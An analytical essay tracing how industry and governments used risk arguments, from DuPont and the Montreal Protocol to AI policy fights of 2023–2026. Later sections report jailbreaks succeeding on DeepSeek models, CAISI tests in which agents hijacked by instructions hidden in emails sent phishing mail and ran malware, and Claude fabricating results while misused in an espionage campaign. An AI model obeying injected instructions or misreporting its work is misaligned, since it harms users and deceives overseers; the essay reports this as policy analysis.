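In September 1986 DuPont and the main American CFC industry group endorsed an international limit on production. On September 16, 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Its members agreed to freeze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the century. Developing countries had ten more years to comply. Members could not buy CFCs from countries outside the agreement, and they could tighten the limits as the science changed.

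Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates did not base the treaty on the ozone hole, because scientists still disagreed about its cause. Decisive measurements from aircraft over Antarctica became public two weeks after the signing. The hole is the usual explanation for the agreement, and it probably made the danger harder to ignore, but its direct effect on the 1987 text is a guess.

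American companies also faced possible rules at home. An environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had agreed to decide in 1987 whether to regulate CFCs further. If only the United States acted, European competitors could keep selling CFCs. An international limit would apply to everyone and create a market for substitutes that cost several times as much. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales, and the original patents had expired long before.

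In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue that DuPont saw a chance to profit from regulation. Some European officials suspected at the time that the Americans already had substitutes. DuPont would then be the bootlegger in the bootleggers and Baptists pattern, though the rule it benefited from did reduce the danger.

DuPont's behaviour in March 1988 makes it less likely that the company had a settled plan of this kind. On March 4 its chief executive, Richard Heckert, wrote to three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFC emissions. On March 15 an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone had declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere too. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. A company that had been waiting to sell the replacements would have had little reason to resist faster cuts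 so late. The public measurements influenced DuPont's decision much more clearly than they influenced the 1987 treaty.

DuPont could still have had a commercial motive despite the timing, since it may have wanted gradual cuts while it built new factories. It had argued against regulation for years and then found a way to make money from it. The record supports the claim that commercial advantage made the change easier, but it is still a guess that DuPont planned the outcome from 1986.

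Substitutes also developed partly because of the rule. In 1986 DuPont said it would need about five years and some regulatory certainty to bring new refrigerants to market. Edward Parson describes in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) how companies that used CFCs cut their use much faster than experts had expected once limits were in place. Electronics manufacturers, which had insisted on a CFC solvent for cleaning circuit boards, switched to water-based cleaners or to methods that needed no cleaning. Anyone who looked only at the substitutes available in 1987 would have underestimated how much restraint was possible.

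The costs of cutting CFCs were low compared with the harm from ozone loss. The EPA estimated that without controls, ozone loss would eventually cause more than three million additional skin-cancer deaths among Americans alive then or born by 2075. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that on the government's own figures, the United States would have gained even if it had been the only country to cut CFCs. That makes ozone an easier problem than an arms race.

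Molina and Rowland eventually got most of what they had asked for. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. They also set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. Chemical companies gained a market in replacements, some of which were powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well. In a 2022 international assessment, scientists projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic.

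Outsiders could check the ozone warning from the start, because the chemistry was public and anyone with the right instrument could sample the air. They can also check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although governments reported almost no production. Researchers used measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

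## From calls for licensing to calls for deregulation, 2023–2025

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies most modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signers did not say how to reduce the risk, which made it easier for people who disagreed about remedies to sign together and left others to propose remedies later.

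On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, suggested licences or registration for anyone developing or releasing a model above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", with testing before release. He was more definite when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were in charge. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Altman said he would create an agency that could grant and revoke licences. He would also require audits by independent experts and set tests that a model had to pass before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape. Asked where the threshold should lie, he suggested models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.

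Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for the much more powerful models that would come as companies approached artificial general intelligence, not for the models of 2023. By his reasoning, the case for licensing would get stronger as models improved.

Senators of both parties liked the idea, and the law firm Pillsbury listed Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among those who supported it. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, instead wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies. Graham told her he could not understand how such a technology would not need its own agency. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* objected that Altman's plan was not ready.

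A licence might also have protected OpenAI from competitors. That is less likely to have been Altman's aim, because he proposed to exempt small companies, researchers and open-source developers. Still, any company trying to catch up with OpenAI would eventually have needed a licence. Altman did not welcome every rule. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a Reuters report from May 25, nine days after the hearing, that OpenAI might leave the European Union if its AI law proved too strict.

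Congress never created the agency. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, a much weaker requirement than a licence. California's legislature went further in 2024 by passing SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, saying such rules should come from the federal government, and the governor vetoed it.

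### The same witness two years later

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, after Donald Trump had become president again and cancelled Biden's order. The hearing would examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could secure American dominance, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). The chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, opened by complaining that Biden's order had "cast AI as dangerous and opaque" and had encouraged states to write burdensome laws. He said that America had to beat China and should regulate AI as lightly as it had regulated the early internet.

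Altman praised Cruz's remarks. According to Fortune (2025), he said winning would take "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that when a senator asked about having the government's standards institute set AI standards, Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

Altman's best-known answer that day was that one kind of rule would be "disastrous", but accounts differ about which kind. Lima-Strong summarizes it as a requirement that developers vet their systems before release. *A live look at the Senate AI hearing* quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who describes it as government approval before release. Cruz, in Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, said all four witnesses had rejected a "heavy-handed regulatory approach". Vetting and approval differ, because a company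 can test its own model without permission. A licence is government approval, so if Wildeford's description is right, Altman was rejecting what he had proposed in 2023.

Altman may have changed his mind about the danger, the competence of governments or what senators wanted to hear. His audience had changed, and so had OpenAI, which now had 500 million weekly users and was building an enormous data centre in Texas. But the company's goal was the same. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) still described its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and he had once said that this technology would require licences.

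### Three companies write to the White House

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what to include in a national AI Action Plan. Just Security found that companies' submissions converged on energy, export controls and federal preemption, meaning national law that overrides state law.

OpenAI (2025) warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It described DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had impressed the industry that January, as proof that America's lead was small and shrinking. Anthropic (2025) wrote more about what the technology could do. It expected AI with the abilities of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or 2027, and said its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in supporting parts of biological weapons development. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology*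 (2025) said policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks".

| Company | Main threat named | Safety testing | State laws | Exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | China overtaking the United States | Voluntary, with legal protection for companies that take part | Override those on frontier model security | Keep chips from China, sell more freely to most other countries |
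| Anthropic | Biological weapons, hacking and theft of models by foreign states | Build government capacity to test, and require tests if the evidence shows critical risks | No request to override them | Tighter chip controls and more money to enforce them |
| Google | Losing America's lead through poor regulation and a shortage of energy | Standards developed with industry and allied countries | Override those on frontier models | Controls that put less burden on American cloud companies |

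OpenAI's proposal on testing contrasts most clearly with 2023, when Altman wanted an agency that could stop a release. The company now wanted a single federal office that would work with developers "on a purely voluntary and optional basis", share classified intelligence with them and help them win government contracts. Companies that took part would get relief from state rules. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Insurance Journal (2025) that part of the incentive should be not having "to go through the state stuff", which he thought would be much worse than federal review. The submission did not specify a level of risk at which anyone would hold a model back.

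OpenAI also cited competition with China when arguing about copyright. It wrote that the race was "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American companies could not rely on fair use, the exception in US law that permits some copying without permission. OpenAI was defending itself against copyright lawsuits over its training data at the time. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* called the claim absurd and pointed out that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to support policies they had wanted before DeepSeek became well known. The newsletter's author disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic.

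Platformer also reported that the word "safety" appeared only once in OpenAI's submission. It appears at least three times, though one is in the name of a government institute and another is in a request for "pro-growth safety and security policies". The miscount barely weakens the argument that companies had learned which words the new administration disliked. Platformer thought Anthropic had hidden its concerns in the language of national security to make them easier to accept.

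That language also suited Anthropic's business. The company asked the government to speed up permits, to aim for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and to identify every job in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video so that AI, some of which Anthropic would sell, could help. But it also said developers "like Anthropic" should have to test their models if evidence showed critical risks to national security, which could cost it money. Google, by contrast, wanted the law to say that developers were not liable when customers misused their models. Fortune (2025) reported that Google also wanted international norms under which only a company's home government could examine its models deeply.

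### Aschenbrenner's argument for a race

None of these companies explained in much detail why a technology that might kill everyone should be built faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had done so in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*. He took the danger as seriously as the signers of the extinction statement did. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If computing power and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, AI could do the work of AI researchers by about 2027.
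2. A company could then run millions of copies at once and fit perhaps a decade of progress into a year or less. This would produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person.
3. Superintelligence would let one country overwhelm another's military. It would also be hard to control, because nobody has a reliable way to supervise a system much smarter than its makers.
4. China could build it too, partly by stealing research that American companies barely protect.
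5. If the Chinese government got there first, it could make its rule permanent and impose it on others.
6. Researchers can probably solve the control problem, but they may need an extra six months at the most dangerous moment, which only a long lead would give them.
7. Start-ups cannot defend such a technology against a foreign intelligence service, and should not decide how a nation uses it.

Aschenbrenner concluded that the US government would and should take charge of building superintelligence, with strict security and help from democratic allies. Once ahead, it could offer other countries a share of the benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves.

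If the fourth and fifth premises are false, the rest is an argument for caution, because an AI that its makers can't control is a reason to slow down unless somebody worse will build it anyway. The sixth premise is also weak. It holds only if the control problem would take more than a month to solve but no more than a year or so, which Aschenbrenner could not have known. He gave reasons for optimism about the research, but other specialists who accepted his timetable thought the problem might take decades.

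He also benefited from the essay. He started an investment fund based on its forecasts, and by 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. This gave him a financial stake in being right about the pace of AI, though starting the fund also suggests that he believed the forecasts.

A critic writing on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people debate AI risk, soon applied Nathan Sears's theory to Aschenbrenner's essay. The critic argued that Aschenbrenner described a race as if he were only observing it, when his essay was helping to create it. He also framed the danger as a threat to the nation, which Sears had found usually prevents cooperation against threats to everyone. The critic thought Aschenbrenner had dismissed a pause in AI development without examining it and was too pessimistic about international agreements. The critic also thought he was too optimistic that a race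 for superintelligence would not end in nuclear war, since a country about to lose its ability to retaliate might attack while it still could.

Several readers defended Aschenbrenner. One thought he sincerely considered China the greater danger and was not using it to distract people from AI. Another agreed that he had neglected the option of treating AI as a threat to humanity, which might allow cooperation with China, but still thought, with much uncertainty, that he was more likely to be right about what to do. A third had moved towards his position out of despair, believing that there was too much political opposition to anything stronger and that national security officials seemed the only powerful people who might listen. Someone also noticed that Sears's definition of failure was circular. The critic admitted putting that part badly and called the definition "quite slippery".

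The defenders' best evidence is that the rivalry began before the essay. In 2017, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The critic can still reply that writing may change what the rivals believe they are competing for. Two countries competing for sales and military advantage can both accept second place, but not if they expect the winner to rule the world. Five months after the essay appeared, a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence, but nobody has shown that the essay was the reason.

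### From Paris to the fight over state laws

The new administration was much less frightened of AI than Aschenbrenner wanted the government to be. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He also used the theory of regulatory capture to argue for fewer regulations, saying that when a dominant company asked for safety regulation, the government should ask whether it would benefit the public or the company. The United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration.

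Vance did mention dangers from abroad. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes his warning that authoritarian governments had used AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance and to spread propaganda. He did not say that American models might escape their makers' control.

The White House published its Action Plan that July. Linklaters' *White House's AI Action Plan* counts more than 90 commitments, reportedly based on over 10,000 public comments. Most of the commitments were about building faster, with quicker permits for data centres, more AI in government and fewer federal rules. The plan also told agencies to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to send federal money. Semafor also noticed a change in foreign policy, from containing China by limiting American technology to spreading that technology as widely as possible.

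The plan was less hostile to safety than Vance's speech. It called for a government centre, the renamed AI Safety Institute, to test frontier models for national security risks such as help with biological weapons, and it supported research on understanding and controlling AI. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said many of the recommendations reflected the company's own submission, though Anthropic still wanted strict export controls and rules requiring more transparency from developers. The officials who wrote the plan evidently accepted some warnings but imposed no obligation that would slow developers down.

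Developers still faced new obligations in the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters of this moratorium argued that without it the country would lose to China. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, who had their own authority to defend, as well as groups worried about children and artists. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times that ten years was far too long when AI was changing so quickly. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

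The vote suggests that invoking China is not enough to win. Cruz had framed the issue as one of national security and the president's party controlled the Senate, but Cruz and all but one of the other Republicans voted to remove the moratorium. In the terms of securitization theory, a speaker with authority made a securitizing move and the audience rejected it. Senators were thinking of more familiar dangers than extinction, such as fake recordings of musicians and chatbots that harm children, which voters wanted addressed.

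After an attempt to put preemption in the annual defence bill failed, the administration tried again without Congress. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that again described a race with foreign adversaries. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. It also directed White House advisers to draft a national law that would replace state rules except in certain areas, including child safety.

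An executive order cannot preempt state law, as TechTarget had explained months earlier, and OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its proposal that preemption would take an act of Congress. Under Trump's order, the administration could threaten states and sue them, but their laws stayed in force unless a judge or Congress decided otherwise. By then California had passed a milder successor to SB 1047 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed a similar law within days of the order. Since the Senate had rejected preemption 99 to 1, the administration has still had to make its case to Congress and the courts in 2026.

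Meanwhile, the industry had begun spending to change who sits in Congress. In August 2025 Leading the Future, a super PAC, started with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The group wants one national framework in place of state laws, and its first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political committees. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, so companies were funding both sides. Bootleggers and Baptists were separate groups that never needed to meet, but an AI company could fill either role, and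 Anthropic could reasonably claim to fill both.

### Whether lighter rules make a country safer

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Gilad Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts the goal of national security, without asking whether the race is real, and argues that the sacrifice could serve that goal only if three assumptions hold: a lead gained through speed lasts, rules slow innovation substantially, and the extra speed adds more to security than the missing rules take away.

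Abiri thinks all three are false. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Against the second, he says clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. Against the third, he says that without rules he expects worse hacking and propaganda in the near future, then wider access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that no country can control.

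His evidence on the first assumption is weaker than it looks. Test scores bunch together as the best models approach full marks, so a gap of two percent may understate the difference in ability. Both sides can also use a short lead to support their case. Abiri says it is not worth sacrificing safety for an advantage that will be gone in months, but someone who believes Aschenbrenner will answer that those months may be the ones that matter. On the second assumption, most of the research Abiri cites concerns environmental regulation. One review he mentions found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, which is a good reason to doubt that safety rules would be ruinous but not to expect them to make anyone faster.

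His first and third answers are also in some tension. If AI capabilities spread across borders within months, American rules alone cannot stop people from getting help with biological weapons by downloading a foreign model. The rules could still reduce the danger from the most capable systems, which come first, and give other countries something to copy.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, blame the warnings more directly. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. They recall that Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer, developed ways to decide how much risk from nuclear technology a society should accept. For nuclear power, he recommended a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers could estimate the risk, but in a democracy other people had to decide whether it was acceptable.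 Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety groups now cite an arms race and "speculative" existential risks to justify making that decision themselves and rushing unreliable systems into military use. They add that developers have borrowed terms such as "safety case" from engineering and removed much of their meaning.

They show that people have used the race to excuse lower standards, and their question about who sets the limit applies well to OpenAI's voluntary scheme. They are less convincing when they treat everyone who worries about extinction as part of the same effort. A person can want stricter tests in the military than anywhere else because they fear that AI will escape human control. Nothing in the 2023 statement favours using AI in weapons.

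There is a good case for lighter rules. Knowledge of biological and nuclear weapons is largely secret, so a federal laboratory can test whether a model gives dangerous help in these areas, but a state agency can't. Fifty sets of rules would cost small companies more than large ones, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) counted more than 781 AI bills in state legislatures. A state can also enforce its laws more easily against a company in California than one in Hangzhou. Rules can delay defenders too. If a hospital must wait a year for a tool that finds holes in its software, attackers can use a foreign model to find them first. At the 2025 hearing, Brad Smith of Microsoft argued that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted, which is a reason to worry about anything that slows American exports.

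Most of this supports replacing state rules with national ones, but the moratorium would have removed the state rules when there was no federal law on frontier models to take their place. The 781 bills also covered subjects ranging from hiring to fake images, and most bills never become law. Cruz's comparison with Europe, whose economy he said was the same size as America's in 1993, is also weak evidence about AI safety. He himself attributed the gap that has opened since then to shale gas as well as technology, and exchange rates account for part of it. The argument about defenders is the strongest, but it concerns how quickly an approval system works and which tools it covers, so it applies more to a badly designed licence than to the publication and reporting rules that California adopted.

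### Captured or ignored

The shift from a warning about extinction to a campaign against state laws has two possible explanations. The campaigners may have co-opted the warning to argue for building AI faster, or they may have ignored it while competition with China and ordinary dislike of regulation drove the campaign. One way to tell which is right is to check whether their argument still holds without the warning.

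Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the danger of superintelligence. Without that danger, the government would have no reason to take over an industry or to treat a lead of a few months as a matter of survival. He did not capture other people's warning in the ordinary sense, since it was partly his own, but he shows how belief in the danger can lead to a race. Anthropic's request for tighter chip controls also depends on the danger, at least in part.

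The case for the moratorium did not depend on warnings about dangerous AI. Cruz argued from the costs of regulation, the success of the internet and the need to beat China, and he could have made the same argument if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. He and Vance treated the warnings as an obstacle, and Google did much the same when it complained that risk was getting too much attention. It is therefore more accurate to say that supporters of the main deregulatory measures of 2025 ignored the warning than that they used it to argue for building AI faster.

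OpenAI is harder to classify. In its submission, it still said AI would be enormously powerful but dropped most of what Altman had once said about controlling it. It argued that this power made China's progress frightening, and used that fear to support requests on copyright, permits and state law that would help OpenAI whether or not they made anyone safer. This is a partial capture by the company whose chief executive had given the warning, but OpenAI did not invent the rivalry with China, and the administration wanted fewer rules before it read the submission.

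Nobody can yet say whether the extinction warning was accurate, because it was about the future and gave no date or probability. There is more evidence for Altman's narrower warning. In 2023 he said that a model able to help create new biological agents should require a licence. Less than two years later, as he was withdrawing the proposal, Anthropic reported that its model was improving at parts of that work, though it did not yet have the capability he had described.

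The companies gained most from the change, chiefly because they never had to get a federal licence, and politicians who opposed regulation gained wealthy allies. The Senate vote showed that the companies did not get everything they paid for. Outsiders had little chance to check either side's claims. Anthropic could say it had confirmed its biological findings in exercises with the American and British government institutes, but it had taken part by choice, and the public could not repeat the tests without access to the same dangerous knowledge. By contrast, anyone could check how well a Chinese model did on a published benchmark, which may be one reason the gap with China was much easier to argue about.

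## Safety findings used against Chinese AI companies, 2025–2026

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and let anyone download it. The model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek had reported spending only about $6 million to train the model it was built on. A week later, shares in Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, fell about 17 percent in a day. Many people concluded that US controls on exporting such chips to China had failed.

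On January 29, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that American controls on chip exports were "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He wrote that the cost of reaching a given level of AI falls to about a quarter each year, but companies spend the savings on better models. DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older for less money, roughly as that trend predicted. Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would still require millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought smugglers could hide tens of thousands of chips but not millions, so the controls would decide whether China had such AI at the same time as the United States. He also wanted to ban the H20, a chip Nvidia could still sell in China.

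This argument did not depend on DeepSeek being unsafe. The safety finding came a week later, when Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology policy, about a test Anthropic had run. The test measured whether a model would produce information about biological weapons that people could not find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did worse than basically any other the company had tested and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He also said he did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might be within a year or so.

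He gave no scores, and publishing the questions would itself have been dangerous. But other researchers had just reached a similar result with a method anyone could repeat. Fortune (2025) reported that a team from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreaks, prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, and all of them worked on R1. Cisco sells security products and so gains from publicity about security holes, but it does not compete with DeepSeek.

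Both tests showed that R1 seldom refused harmful requests, but not that it was capable of helping someone make a weapon. A shortage of chips would not make R1 refuse more often, though it might keep later models from becoming capable enough to give dangerous help when they fail to refuse.

Amodei wanted export controls mainly to gain time. He told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it might use six months of that lead to make its own systems safe. He thought opponents of American safety laws were "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down, and he hoped export controls would allow both a lead and some caution. Leopold Aschenbrenner had wanted a lead for the same purpose, but slowing a rival puts less pressure on American companies to hurry than trying to outrun it. Amodei admitted that the plan might be futile. He also said he would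 be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, which would have addressed the test result more directly than export controls.

### Chips as the remedy

Companies need a US government licence to sell China chips that exceed certain performance limits. The first limits, in October 2022, combined a chip's computing power with how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections, and sold it in China until the government extended the limits to cover it a year later. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, including H800s, H20s and some H100s that Amodei thought must have been smuggled. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied with the export controls.

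Other rules cover fast memory and chipmaking machines. Christian Chung, a former US intelligence officer, explains in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* that Cold War controls denied an enemy specific weapons or technologies, while the chip controls try to slow a whole technological ecosystem. He favours the chip controls but thinks officials have enforced them haphazardly. When officials blacklist one front company, others appear faster than officials can respond.

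The controls have still hurt Chinese companies. In testimony to Congress, Fist quoted DeepSeek's founder as saying that the company's problem had never been funding but the embargo on high-end chips. Chinese suppliers cannot yet make up the shortfall. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

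In that paper, Anthropic counts almost any result in favour of tighter controls. If Chinese models trail, it concludes that the controls are working, and if they nearly catch up, it concludes that the controls have loopholes. Both explanations may be right, but together they mean that no outcome would count against the policy. It would be more informative to track how many chips Chinese companies have and how their models improve as that number changes.

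Nvidia argues that when it cannot sell chips in China, its customers buy from Huawei instead and help Huawei catch up. When ChinaTalk put this to Amodei, he agreed that China would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years, but thought this hardly mattered because the critical period would come by 2030. Chung adds that Beijing would develop its own chips whatever the United States sold it. Nvidia would profit from the sales, but its argument is stronger if powerful AI takes longer to arrive than Amodei expects.

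The government's policy favoured each side in turn. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20, which stopped sales, and in July it said it would allow them again.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

In its Action Plan, the White House told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to evaluate Chinese models. NIST published the results on September 30, 2025, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models itself instead of using the company's own service.

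In CAISI's tests, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and one American model cost 35 percent less to use at a similar level of performance. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in something an AI agent will read for its user, such as an email. Agents using the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and ran malicious software.

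CAISI cautioned that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and said it was not endorsing any model, according to MeriTalk. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was less careful in the press release, calling DeepSeek "adversary AI" and saying its weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested no foreign models other than DeepSeek's. Lutnick also treated poor performance as part of the danger, although a model that is worse at hacking is usually less of a threat.

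Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman from Illinois, told Axios he hoped CAISI's test results would win support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act (*AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025). He had helped introduce the bill in February, largely because DeepSeek's app could send Americans' data to China. The tests had little to do with that worry, since a model running on an agency's own computers need not send anything to DeepSeek. The hijacking result was a better reason to keep the model out of government offices, but requiring agencies to use only models that pass a hijacking test would have addressed that risk more directly and also excluded American models that failed.

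In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who makes AI models with their safeguards removed, argued that CAISI's evaluation was protectionism. He pointed out that CAISI had found no spyware or hidden back doors in DeepSeek's models, and objected that some of the benchmarks were secret, so nobody else could repeat them. He said the models were easy to jailbreak because the company had spent less on safety training, but that doesn't make them less likely to comply with malicious requests. He also wrongly claimed that CAISI had left out other open models, when it had included OpenAI's gpt-oss.

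CAISI's later work makes it harder to dismiss the first evaluation as propaganda. In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models but cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI had chosen the benchmarks before it saw the results. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a model from another Chinese company seemed better at resisting hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open models CAISI had tested. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. It still answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, and it never refused to develop working attacks on software when CAISI stated no malicious purpose.

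CAISI also warned that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however good they are. An open-weight model is one whose maker lets people download the numbers that make it work. The warning applies to gpt-oss as much as to GLM-5.2, so it is a reason for caution about capable open models from any country.

### The espionage report

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty companies and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. The report also disclosed that Claude had sometimes invented results. A day later, Anthropic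 corrected a statement that had greatly exaggerated the speed of the attack.

The evidence came from Anthropic's investigation of how its customers had used Claude. The company recommended that defenders use AI, that developers improve their safeguards, and that the industry share information about threats. It did not ask for limits on open models or on China.

Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, said the government had to intervene, according to Common Dreams. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him. LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open models "regulated out of existence", The Stack reported. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, according to The Decoder.

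The announcement itself gives LeCun's charge little support. Claude is a closed model, available only through services that Anthropic or its partners control, so an attack that used it is weak evidence for restricting open models. The attack is some evidence for closed models, since Anthropic could see the hackers and ban them, which DeepSeek could not do to someone running R1 at home. LeCun also had interests of his own, since Meta had built its AI strategy around open models and he was soon to leave and start an open-source company, AMI Labs, which raised €1 billion, according to TechCentral.ie.

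In a more general reply, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) that critics called a bill an attack on open source even when it placed no restrictions on open models and imposed expensive duties on closed ones. If he described the bill correctly, fear for open models cannot explain all the opposition to safety rules.

Security specialists had a stronger complaint than LeCun's, which was that Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attack, such as the web addresses the hackers used. Companies that report an attack usually publish these so that others can look for the same hackers in their own networks. One researcher wrote that little of Anthropic's account could be verified. The Stack also mentioned that OpenAI and the security firm Volexity had reported hackers with suspected links to China using AI a month earlier, and Volexity had included such traces.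 Outsiders therefore had good reason to believe that this kind of hacking was happening, but not to accept Anthropic's estimate of how much of the attack the AI had carried out alone.

Three weeks later, Anthropic did use the case to argue for measures against China. On December 2, Tarun Chhabra, who runs the company's national security work, told a Senate subcommittee that the campaign was "a harbinger, not an anomaly" (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He asked for stricter controls on chips and chip-making machines, and for limits on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips and their access to American models. When he described the campaign, he did not mention that only a few of the attacks had succeeded or that Claude had invented results.

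Chip controls would not have stopped hackers using an American model on American computers. Limits on access to the model would have been more relevant, though a spy agency can lie about its identity. A hacker known as the Grugq asked why, if China was doing so well in AI, its hackers had to use Anthropic. The question was a joke about the company's claims, but it also suggests a better argument for chip controls than Chhabra's. If Chinese models are worse, hackers have a reason to use American services, where somebody may catch them.

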